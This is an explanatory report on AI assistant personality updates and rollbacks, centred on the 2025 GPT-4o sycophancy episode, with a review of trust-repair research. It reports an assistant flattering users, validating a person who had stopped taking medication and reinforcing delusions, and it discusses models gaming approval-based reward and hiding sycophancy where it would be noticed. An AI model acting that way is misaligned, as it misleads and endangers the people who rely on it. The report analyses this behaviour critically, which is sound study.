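# How public trust in an AI assistant recovers after a personality update is rolled back

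## What a personality update changes, and what it means to trust an assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Each assistant has a recognizable manner, which includes how warm it is, how readily it agrees, and how long its answers are. A personality update is a change to that default manner, whether the company intended it or it was a side effect of something else.

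Such updates are frequent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to ChatGPT, list five between January and May 2026. One made the default personality more conversational, and the next made the tone more measured. Two in March cut needless caveats and teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and one in May reduced long or bullet-heavy answers.

Companies sometimes withdraw an update that goes badly. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after a change to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Withdrawing an update restores the old behavior fairly quickly, but it is much harder to tell whether it restores users' trust, because no known study has measured trust before, during and after such a withdrawal. The direct evidence is mostly companies' own accounts. Other evidence comes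 by analogy from research on trust between people, trust in machines and product recalls.

### Where behavior can change

An assistant's manner comes from several layers, and a company can alter any one of them while leaving the others alone.

The deepest is post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves as an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users liked the answer. The result depends on how the signals are weighted, so adding a new one can change an assistant's manner even if nobody asked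 for that change.

Companies also train an assistant's manner on purpose, a practice known as character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and sycophantic ones. A second model answered prompts while following those statements, and the model in training learned to favor such answers over its own. It then trained on self-descriptions and conversations with itself that it had generated in character. On three small open models, the resulting personas were harder to break than personas set by written instructions. The study did not test a rollback, but it suggests that adding an instruction is a weak way to correct a manner instilled by training.

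Those written instructions form the next layer, the system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI introduced a more conversational personality in January 2026 by changing this text. A line or two can affect more than style. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described problems in the company's programming assistant, including an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but after release, performance fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

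Default settings matter because few people change them. To shorten waits, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning its programming assistant did before answering, and users began to report that it felt less intelligent. The company added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most users stayed on the default. To them, the assistant's character had changed, although this was not strictly a personality update.

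Memory can have a similar effect. A bug in the same product repeatedly discarded the assistant's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. OpenAI reported that memory carried over between conversations had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Finally, routing determines which model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI was directing conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it considered better suited to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's router could automatically select the model that had just received February's new tone. Users could therefore get the new tone without choosing that model.

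These layers interact. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written after the GPT-4o episode, points out that sycophancy arises from training data, context and the framing of prompts together, so no single setting controls it.

Some layers are much easier to reverse than others. A company can change text or configuration, such as a system prompt, a default or a routing rule, within hours. It can reverse post-training quickly only by restoring an earlier model, which undoes the whole update. OpenAI took around 24 hours to do this in April 2025, using an altered system prompt as a stopgap. Removing one unwanted trait while keeping the update's other improvements requires more training and testing. Even when the technical step is short, users may wait weeks for it, as four cases from 2026 show.

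| Layer | What changed | Date of change | Reversed or fixed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Length limits in Claude Code (Anthropic) | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |
| Conversation memory | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning (Anthropic) | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Setting | "Extended" thinking time in ChatGPT, lowered by mistake (OpenAI) | January 10 | February 4 | 25 |
| Default setting | Reasoning effort in Claude Code (Anthropic) | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |

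Most of that time was spent noticing the problem, finding its cause or deciding that the change had been a mistake. The slowest case in the table involved a setting that Anthropic could have restored on any day.

### A product that changes in place

People who install a program on their own computer can usually see its version number and postpone the next update. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can replace the model without changing the name or interface, and the user's next message goes to the new model. Ordinary subscribers mostly have to use the version OpenAI provides. Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models have somewhat more control, because they can choose a dated version or a name that always points to the latest one.

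Companies often give users poor notice of personality updates. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later called this an error. Sometimes a company cannot describe the change even if it wants to. When OpenAI released an update in August 2024, it told users that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. It released the update anyway, saying that users tended to prefer it.

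Users who suspect a change have trouble proving it, because an assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The maker may have trouble confirming it too. The three faults in Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The developer Willison (2026) remarked afterwards in *24th April 2026* that the high volume of complaints had been based on real faults. For weeks, users had been right about the product while its maker could not confirm it, which can damage trust separately from the faults themselves.

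The stakes are also more personal than with most software. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief.

### What counts as a rollback

A rollback withdraws an update and returns users to an earlier version. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. A rollback can also change only one part of a system, as when Anthropic deleted its length limits without changing the model.

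A patch keeps the new version in service and adjusts it. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, described one from December 2026. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often, and some users then found that ChatGPT never used their names unless asked. The company admitted to overcorrecting and shipped an adjustment without going back to an older version.

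A retrained fix changes the model through further post-training. One example is the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI trained to recognize signs of distress more accurately, although that update did not follow a withdrawal. Retirement permanently removes an old model and moves its users to a newer one. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A company retires a model because it has something it considers better, whereas it rolls back an update because it has judged the update a mistake. To a user who liked the old model, retirement and rollback can still feel much the same, since both take away a familiar version.

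A company that says "we fixed it" may have rolled back the update, patched it or retrained the model, and which one it did affects what people can check. Users have already used the version a rollback restores, so they can compare it with what they remember. A patched or retrained model is new to everyone. These categories can overlap in practice. When Anthropic reversed a cut to its default reasoning level, most models returned to the old level, but its newest was set even higher. None of these remedies undoes what people did on the faulty version's advice.

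### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from workplace research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not it can monitor the other. For an assistant, trust is a user's willingness to depend on it, or on its maker, when a mistake would have consequences. Asking whether two medicines are safe to take together requires much more trust than asking for a limerick.

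Trustworthiness is whether the assistant or its maker deserves trust. Mayer and colleagues discuss it mainly as the trusting party perceives it. For assistants, it is better to reserve the word for whether trust is deserved, because a personality update can make an assistant seem more trustworthy while making it less so, or the reverse.

Reliance is what users do, such as following advice or continuing to use the product. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use machines such as autopilots, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. People may trust a machine but not use it because they lack the time to engage it or because it takes more effort than it is worth. Conversely, Mayer and colleagues observe that people will cooperate with someone they distrust when they have no alternative.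 An employee whose firm pays for only one assistant will probably keep using it after a scandal, so steady usage is weak evidence that trust has survived.

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three grounds, along with each person's general readiness to trust:

- **Ability** is competence in a particular domain. An assistant may be excellent at code and poor at judging a business plan, which is why the authors insist that "do you trust them?" needs the follow-up "trust them to do what?"
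- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is the belief that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable. Evidence for it includes consistency over time and a match between words and deeds.

A bad update can damage trust in several ways. Users have reason to doubt the assistant's ability if its answers become careless, and its benevolence if it flatters them because flattery scored well in training. They have reason to doubt the company's integrity if it changed the product silently after promising openness.

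Applying this scheme to software is an analogy, and a strained one in places. The scheme was designed for relations between individuals in organizations, and its definition of trust assumes a party who seems to act by choice. Lee and See supply a partial translation, replacing ability with performance (what the machine does), integrity with process (how it works), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers made it). Purpose is the useful one here because a user can ask what the designers were aiming at without assuming that the software has goodwill, and that is a question about the company.

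Lee and See also argue that trust should match what a system can do, which they call calibration. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration also requires trust to change when the system does, so silent updates are particularly harmful. A user who had learned from long experience which questions an assistant handled well would have no cue that this had changed. A company recovering from a bad update therefore should not simply aim to restore trust to its earlier level, which may have been too high.

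### Trust in the assistant and trust in the company

Research on workplaces gives some reason to treat trust in an assistant separately from trust in its maker. Lee and See cite findings that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organization depends more on whether it supports them and treats them fairly. No comparable result is available for assistants and their makers, but the two kinds of trust can plainly differ. Willison attributed the Claude Code episode to the software around the models rather than the models themselves. A programmer could accept that, think as well of the model as before, and still doubt the company's testing. A rollback changes the assistant but leaves in place whatever process let the bad update through.

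A user's trust in an assistant and reliance on it can both be high while its trustworthiness is low. In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner spends some weeks asking an assistant whether to open a second shop. A recent update has made the assistant flattering, so it calls the plan inspired and ignores the rent, which would take most of the likely profit. She enjoys the conversations, comes to trust the assistant's business judgment, and relies on it when she signs a five-year lease. The assistant's trustworthiness on this question has been low since the update, but nothing has yet gone wrong that she could see. If surveyed that week, she would have said she was satisfied and trusted the assistant. Something like this can happen in a company's own testing. OpenAI acknowledged that the small group who tried the April 2025 version of GPT-4o before its general release seemed to like it.

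Then the company rolls the update back. When she asks the restored version about borrowing to fit out the shop, it immediately brings up the rent. The assistant is now more trustworthy, but she may well trust it less, either because it seems cold or because she has realized that the earlier praise meant little. Her reliance on it may hardly change, since she still uses it for orders and invoices. If she later reads that testers had noticed something wrong before the release, she may keep using the assistant for those tasks but stop believing the company when it announces an improvement.

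## Deciding to roll back, and choosing the version to restore

OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within six days. The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and subtle changes to make the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Saturday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he had also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix.

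Users were already complaining. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

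OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, spreading the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

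### How the flattery got in

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

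Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 15% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.755 and the flattering one 0.73, so training still favors honesty. If a second change favors flattery just as strongly and also carries a weight of 15%, the primary signal's share falls to 70%, and the flattering answer scores 0.76 to the honest answer's 0.71. Training in this example starts to favor flattery once the new signals pass 20% of the total, so a company that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

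Thumbs data is also a risky reward because users are rating answers to their own prompts. The AI newsletter Interconnects quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that this probably leads to sycophancy. Someone who asks about her own business plan wants to hear that it is good, and she rates the answer long before she finds out whether the advice was sound. A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up because it usually means something went wrong.

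### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The fullest account of the decision comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, giving different people different versions and comparing their reactions. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

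HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these objections against the good test results and released HH. It later called this the wrong decision.

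The company's account differs on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had identified the problem by name. Their account would be a worse sign for OpenAI's next release, because it would mean the company went ahead despite a specific warning rather than failing to interpret a vague one. Internal records could settle which account is right. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the launch and what the company had known about sycophancy beforehand. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI in June 2026 with a subpoena demanding records on sycophancy, among other subjects.

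There was a case for releasing HH, because users who tried it liked it and the few specialists with misgivings could not quantify them. But the A/B test was poor evidence of whether those misgivings were justified. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to win approval would do well on such a test whether or not its answers helped users.

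The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, could have provided a more independent check. But none of those in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models prohibited it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI overruled the vibe check, which was the only remaining step likely to catch the problem.

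The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the expert testers should have a veto. If they sense that something is wrong, he writes, the company must at least find out why before it launches. This would sometimes delay a good update over a false alarm, but that seems acceptable for a personality change, since users lose little by waiting another week. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release.

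### The version OpenAI brought back

After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* told users that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", but did not give its name or date. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that it was a version released in late March 2025, known internally as GG. The date matches OpenAI's release notes, where the company said it had reverted "the most recent update" and listed the previous one under March 27. Users could work out which version they had, but only by reading the notes closely.

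OpenAI was restoring GG, a version its chief executive had just criticized in public. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covered both GG and HH. The Decoder was reporting his complaint by April 28, the day the rollback began.

OpenAI chose GG partly for its abilities. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March update had improved math, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. The March release notes describe cleaner code that ran more reliably and a better understanding of requests with several parts. Willison (2025) noted at the time that the model had taken second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

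Restoring GG was a defensible choice in an emergency. It had been in service for a month, OpenAI knew how to run it, and users had objected to it far less than to HH. An older version would have made ChatGPT worse at work that many people relied on. But the people who benefited from better code were often not the ones at risk from flattery. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. For them, a version that was slightly worse at programming but more willing to disagree might have been a better choice.

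*M-CARE* (2026), a catalog of behavioral failures in AI models, describes the older version, GG, more favorably. It classifies GPT-4o before the April update as "not pathologically sycophantic" and attributes the condition to the update. But its account relies on OpenAI's public communications from that month, so it is not independent evidence that GG was sound.

### What "fixed" can mean

By the end of April, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had removed HH. To say that ChatGPT no longer flattered people, it also needed a standard for acceptable behavior and a test of whether GG met it. The Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, provided the standard, but the release process still had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI was therefore hardly better equipped to judge GG than it had been to judge HH before release. When it described GG as "more balanced",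 it was comparing GG with the version that had just failed.

Outside checks at the time could not settle the question either. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first entertained the idea in a "philosophical or metaphorical sense", then said that no evidence supported it literally. That was a saner answer than some users had received from HH, but it was only one reply to one question. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked whether the problem had gone away and what the tests would have shown if the company had run them.

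Later events suggest that returning to GG left a serious problem in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases were not confined to one version, and the count doesn't establish how many an older model would have prevented.

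A rollback can therefore fix an incident without fixing the trait behind it. This matters for trust because users will tend to assume that the trait has been fixed too. Someone who stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice during the HH weekend, then read that OpenAI had restored a balanced version, might well have started again with more confidence than GG deserved. OpenAI did say it was still testing further fixes, but a clearer statement would have named the restored version and admitted that it had a milder form of the same fault.

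### Ways of withdrawing an update

A company in OpenAI's position has four main options, and it can use several in turn. The table's entries for a shutdown are based only on reasoning, because OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout.

| Option | Speed | Completeness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | Hours | Partial, since trained habits remain in the model | Obvious flattery disappears while subtler flattery continues |
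| Roll back fully | About a day for GPT-4o | Removes the whole update, including its improvements | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Take the assistant offline | Potentially very fast | Stops new harm but repairs nothing | People lose a tool they depend on |
| Retrain | Months | Can address the cause | The new model may have faults of its own |

OpenAI's Sunday-night patch shows the appeal of the first option. Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the patch, which a well-known hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects "but found an antidote". OpenAI later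 confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause. If the company had accepted the first diagnosis and stopped at the patch, it would have left HH in service.

Instructing the model not to be sycophantic, instead of rolling it back, would have been a mistake for two reasons. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, pointed out that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the habit is in its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and an instruction cannot simply switch it off. Adler raised a more worrying possibility in an interview for *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). He said that such an instruction might instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users had caught HH because its praise was absurd, so a patch that removed only the absurd praise would make the remaining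 sycophancy harder for them to notice.

A full rollback avoids this difficulty because it replaces the model itself. The company also knows how the older version performs in normal use. In this case, however, the rollback removed everything useful in HH, including its improved problem-solving and its changes to how ChatGPT saved memories. A rollback works only if the company has kept a suitable earlier version that it can still run at full scale.

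Taking the assistant offline would have been drastic, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and many of them used it for work unrelated to the fault. A company could also withdraw only the affected model and move its users to a different one, but they would then face another sudden change in the assistant's manner. A shutdown is easier to justify when the harm is severe and no earlier version is safe to restore. OpenAI had an earlier version, GG, ready to restore and judged it good enough.

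Retraining is the only option that can remove the cause while keeping the improvements. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

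Even this did not fully fix the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and disagreed more often, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn and was more likely overall to flatter than to push back. Some users also disliked its new manner, which they found cold.

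OpenAI's sequence made sense, at least as far as the rollback. The patch reduced the harm within hours, and the rollback removed HH within about another day. Hundreds of millions of people then used GG, a version chosen in an emergency, for more than three months. A company choosing a version to restore should expect it to stay in use that long and judge it by how it would perform over months.

### Signs that a restored version is not clean

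Complaints that predate an update are one warning sign that the previous version may have the same problem. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out on March 27, so some of those emails may well have been about the version before it. Going back one version further, to the one before GG, might not have been enough.

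The older version, GG, also shows the fault without having the suspected cause. OpenAI wrote that the April update, HH, "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data, and Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use. If he read it correctly, OpenAI trained GG without that signal, so something else in the training must have contributed to GG's sycophancy. OpenAI's first post makes this less certain, since it describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Either way, the changes introduced in HH cannot be the whole explanation, because GG was sycophantic without them.

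High scores can also be a bad sign when they come from the kind of measure that failed to catch the faulty version. GG's LM Arena ranking depended on people's votes, and the Times links the change in ChatGPT's character to a series of updates in early 2025 that increased usage. Neither fact proves that GG flattered people, but user approval had just misled OpenAI about HH, so it could not show that GG was safe.

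Mowshowitz suggests a stricter rule for choosing which version to restore. Discussing models that learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, he argues that developers who find such a trick probably have to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the model learned it, because the general habit is too hard to suppress afterwards. Applied by analogy to GPT-4o, this rule would mean looking for the point at which the flattery began, instead of restoring the last version from before the public complained.

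To find that point, a company can run the same conversations on several earlier versions and compare the spread of the results as well as the averages. The *LLM Spirals of Delusion* audit scored GPT-5 on escalation, a negative behavior, and found a mean intensity of only 0.28 but a standard deviation of 0.44 across conversations. Most conversations were mild and a few were much worse, so a short test could easily miss the worst ones.

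The company also has to test the version it is serving. The same audit compared its results from early October 2025 with a benchmark from mid-August, using the API, through which outside developers reach a model. GPT-4o behaved much as before, but GPT-5's pattern of behavior had completely reversed.

Outsiders now have less chance to check GG, the March version. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), developers could reach it through the API under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which always pointed to the latest version. OpenAI removed that name on February 17, 2026.

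## Choosing between apology, explanation and promise

After a company rolls back an update, it has to decide what to tell the people who used it. This is part of trust repair, meaning words or actions intended to raise trust after something has damaged it. Esterwood and Robert (2022), who study how people work with robots, listed the four usual replies: apologies, denials, explanations and promises.

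The best reply depends largely on whether people think the developer lacked a skill they were relying on (a competence violation) or broke a principle they expected it to keep (an integrity violation). An update that makes the assistant flatter users can look like either. Silence seems to work badly in both cases. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which declining to comment neither cleared an accused person nor suggested that they would do better in future.

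None of the experiments described here involved a rollback, so whatever they suggest about one is an analogy.

### Why the same apology can help or hurt

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes the standard experiment on this question. In it, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter confronted the candidate with a report from her last employer that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

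A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales and leaves out the cases where the board cleared her.

| Accusation | Proof of guilt | Integrity: apology | Integrity: denial | Would hire: apology | Would hire: denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | None | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
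| Broke them on purpose | None | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Did not know the rules | Board ruling | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Broke them on purpose | Board ruling | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When there was no proof, apologizing helped the candidate accused of ignorance, while denial worked much better for the one accused of cheating. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people interpret evidence. Competent people sometimes fail, so people infer little about someone's ability from one failure, and an apology signals improvement with little harm to the person's reputation. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they take one admitted act of cheating as a sign of dishonest character. Good conduct afterwards does little to change that impression, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

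The first experiment did not show this pattern on the questions about taking a risk on the candidate, which come closest to trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The second experiment did. Neither reply fully restored her standing. Before they heard the accusation, students in a pilot study had rated their willingness to hire her at about 5.

The board's ruling matters most for anyone who is guilty. When the candidate had cheated on purpose, both replies left her integrity rating equally low, but students were much more willing to hire her if she had confessed. Kim and colleagues were more worried that lying had barely hurt the cheater on most measures, which gives a guilty person good reason to try it. A company accused of exploiting its users faces the same temptation, so its bare denial should get little weight until records support it.

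### What a promise adds, and what a lie takes away

The candidate's apology included a promise, so that experiment cannot show which of the two helped. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the apology from the promise in a money game with 262 people. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

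The researchers scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to always return $9, both or neither. The table shows how often participants passed the money in rounds three to six, estimated from the partner's average earnings.

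| Message before round three | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 37% |
| Apology | 63% | 40% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% |
| Both | 81% | 52% |

The promise clearly helped, while the apology alone had no statistically significant effect. Apologies may still help, since this one gave no explanation and offered no repayment. The researchers also tested the apology-only groups at a different time from the rest, which weakens the comparison.

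The promise mostly made trust return sooner. According to the researchers' statistical model, it raised the share of people passing by 58 percentage points in round three and 35 points in round four. By round six the difference was only 7 points, which could have been chance. By then, participants who had received no promise had seen the partner play fairly three times, which was about as convincing as a promise.

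Lies did more lasting damage than lost money alone. Among participants who received no message before round three, those the partner had lied to were 36 points less likely to pass in round six than those who had only lost money, and the model projected that the gap would persist. Lies also weakened a later promise, which raised passing in round three by only about 7 points, compared with 58 when the partner had not lied.

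This suggests that a company's promise is most useful in the first days after a rollback, before users have seen much of the restored assistant. But that is also when the company knows least about the failure. OpenAI, for example, prematurely announced an "antidote" to the flattery. The employee who announced it may well have believed it, but users could not see his intentions, just as participants in the game could not see their partner's intentions, only that his statements had turned out to be false. In the first few days, a company would do better to promise something it controls, such as publishing its findings by a certain date, than to promise that the fault is gone.

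### How much words help after a machine fails

Research on robots gives less reason to think words matter much. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis in which Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. They compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt, which helps separate the effect of the words from trust that returns by itself. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

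Single experiments can look more encouraging. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people played a game with a robot, and it helped repair trust when the robot justified a mistake, promised to improve or denied the mistake. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on construction tasks. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in one task and 38% in the other.

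Most of that recovery was in how people rated the robot's communication and interaction. Their trust in its competence recovered only partly. An apology may therefore make a machine seem more agreeable without fully convincing people that it will do its job properly, which is a particular problem for an assistant whose fault was being too agreeable.

The content of an explanation also seems to matter. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hospital in which robots delivered medicine. For each of 60 deliveries, participants chose whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. Robots working alone failed about a quarter of the time and then gave one of several kinds of message. The researchers used these choices to estimate how each outcome changed participants' trust.

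| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot failed and denied a mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Robot failed and explained briefly | 83% | 0% |
| Robot failed and explained at length | 74% | 10% |
| Robot failed, apologized and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |

These estimates come from only 16 people, so the exact ranking of the messages means little. The long explanations also went beyond the cause of the error. In one, the robot said that a smudge on its camera had confused it and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens. News of the repair may have helped more than the extra detail. A company should probably also say what it has fixed, because explaining the cause alone gives users no reason to expect anything different.

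The clearest difference is that a successful delivery restored trust about twice as often as the best message did. At that rate, about half of the people with low trust would regain it after three successful deliveries in a row.

Explanations can also take time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help. It told one group only "I'm busy", and told the other that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Trust fell in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it.

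A company that surveyed users on the day of its announcement might therefore conclude too early that its explanation had failed. But the result is weaker than those ratings suggest, because on a longer questionnaire trust fell by about 6 points out of 100 in both groups. The robot also had an excellent excuse, since it was rescuing someone, so the experiment gives no reason to think that an explanation helps when the true reason is discreditable.

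### Repeated failures and broken promises

By 2023, experiments suggested that apologies, explanations and promises work less well when failures continue. That year, Esterwood and Robert published a study of 240 people working with a robot that failed three times and tried to repair trust after each failure. According to the University of Michigan, where both worked, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust.

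That may be too strong because, as Webb and colleagues point out, the failures kept coming and trust may not have had time to recover between them. An assistant's failures can be months apart. Esterwood still seems right to advise that a robot master a task before it tries to win back anyone's trust. Otherwise it may lose that trust for good, and later improvement may not help because people no longer give it a chance.

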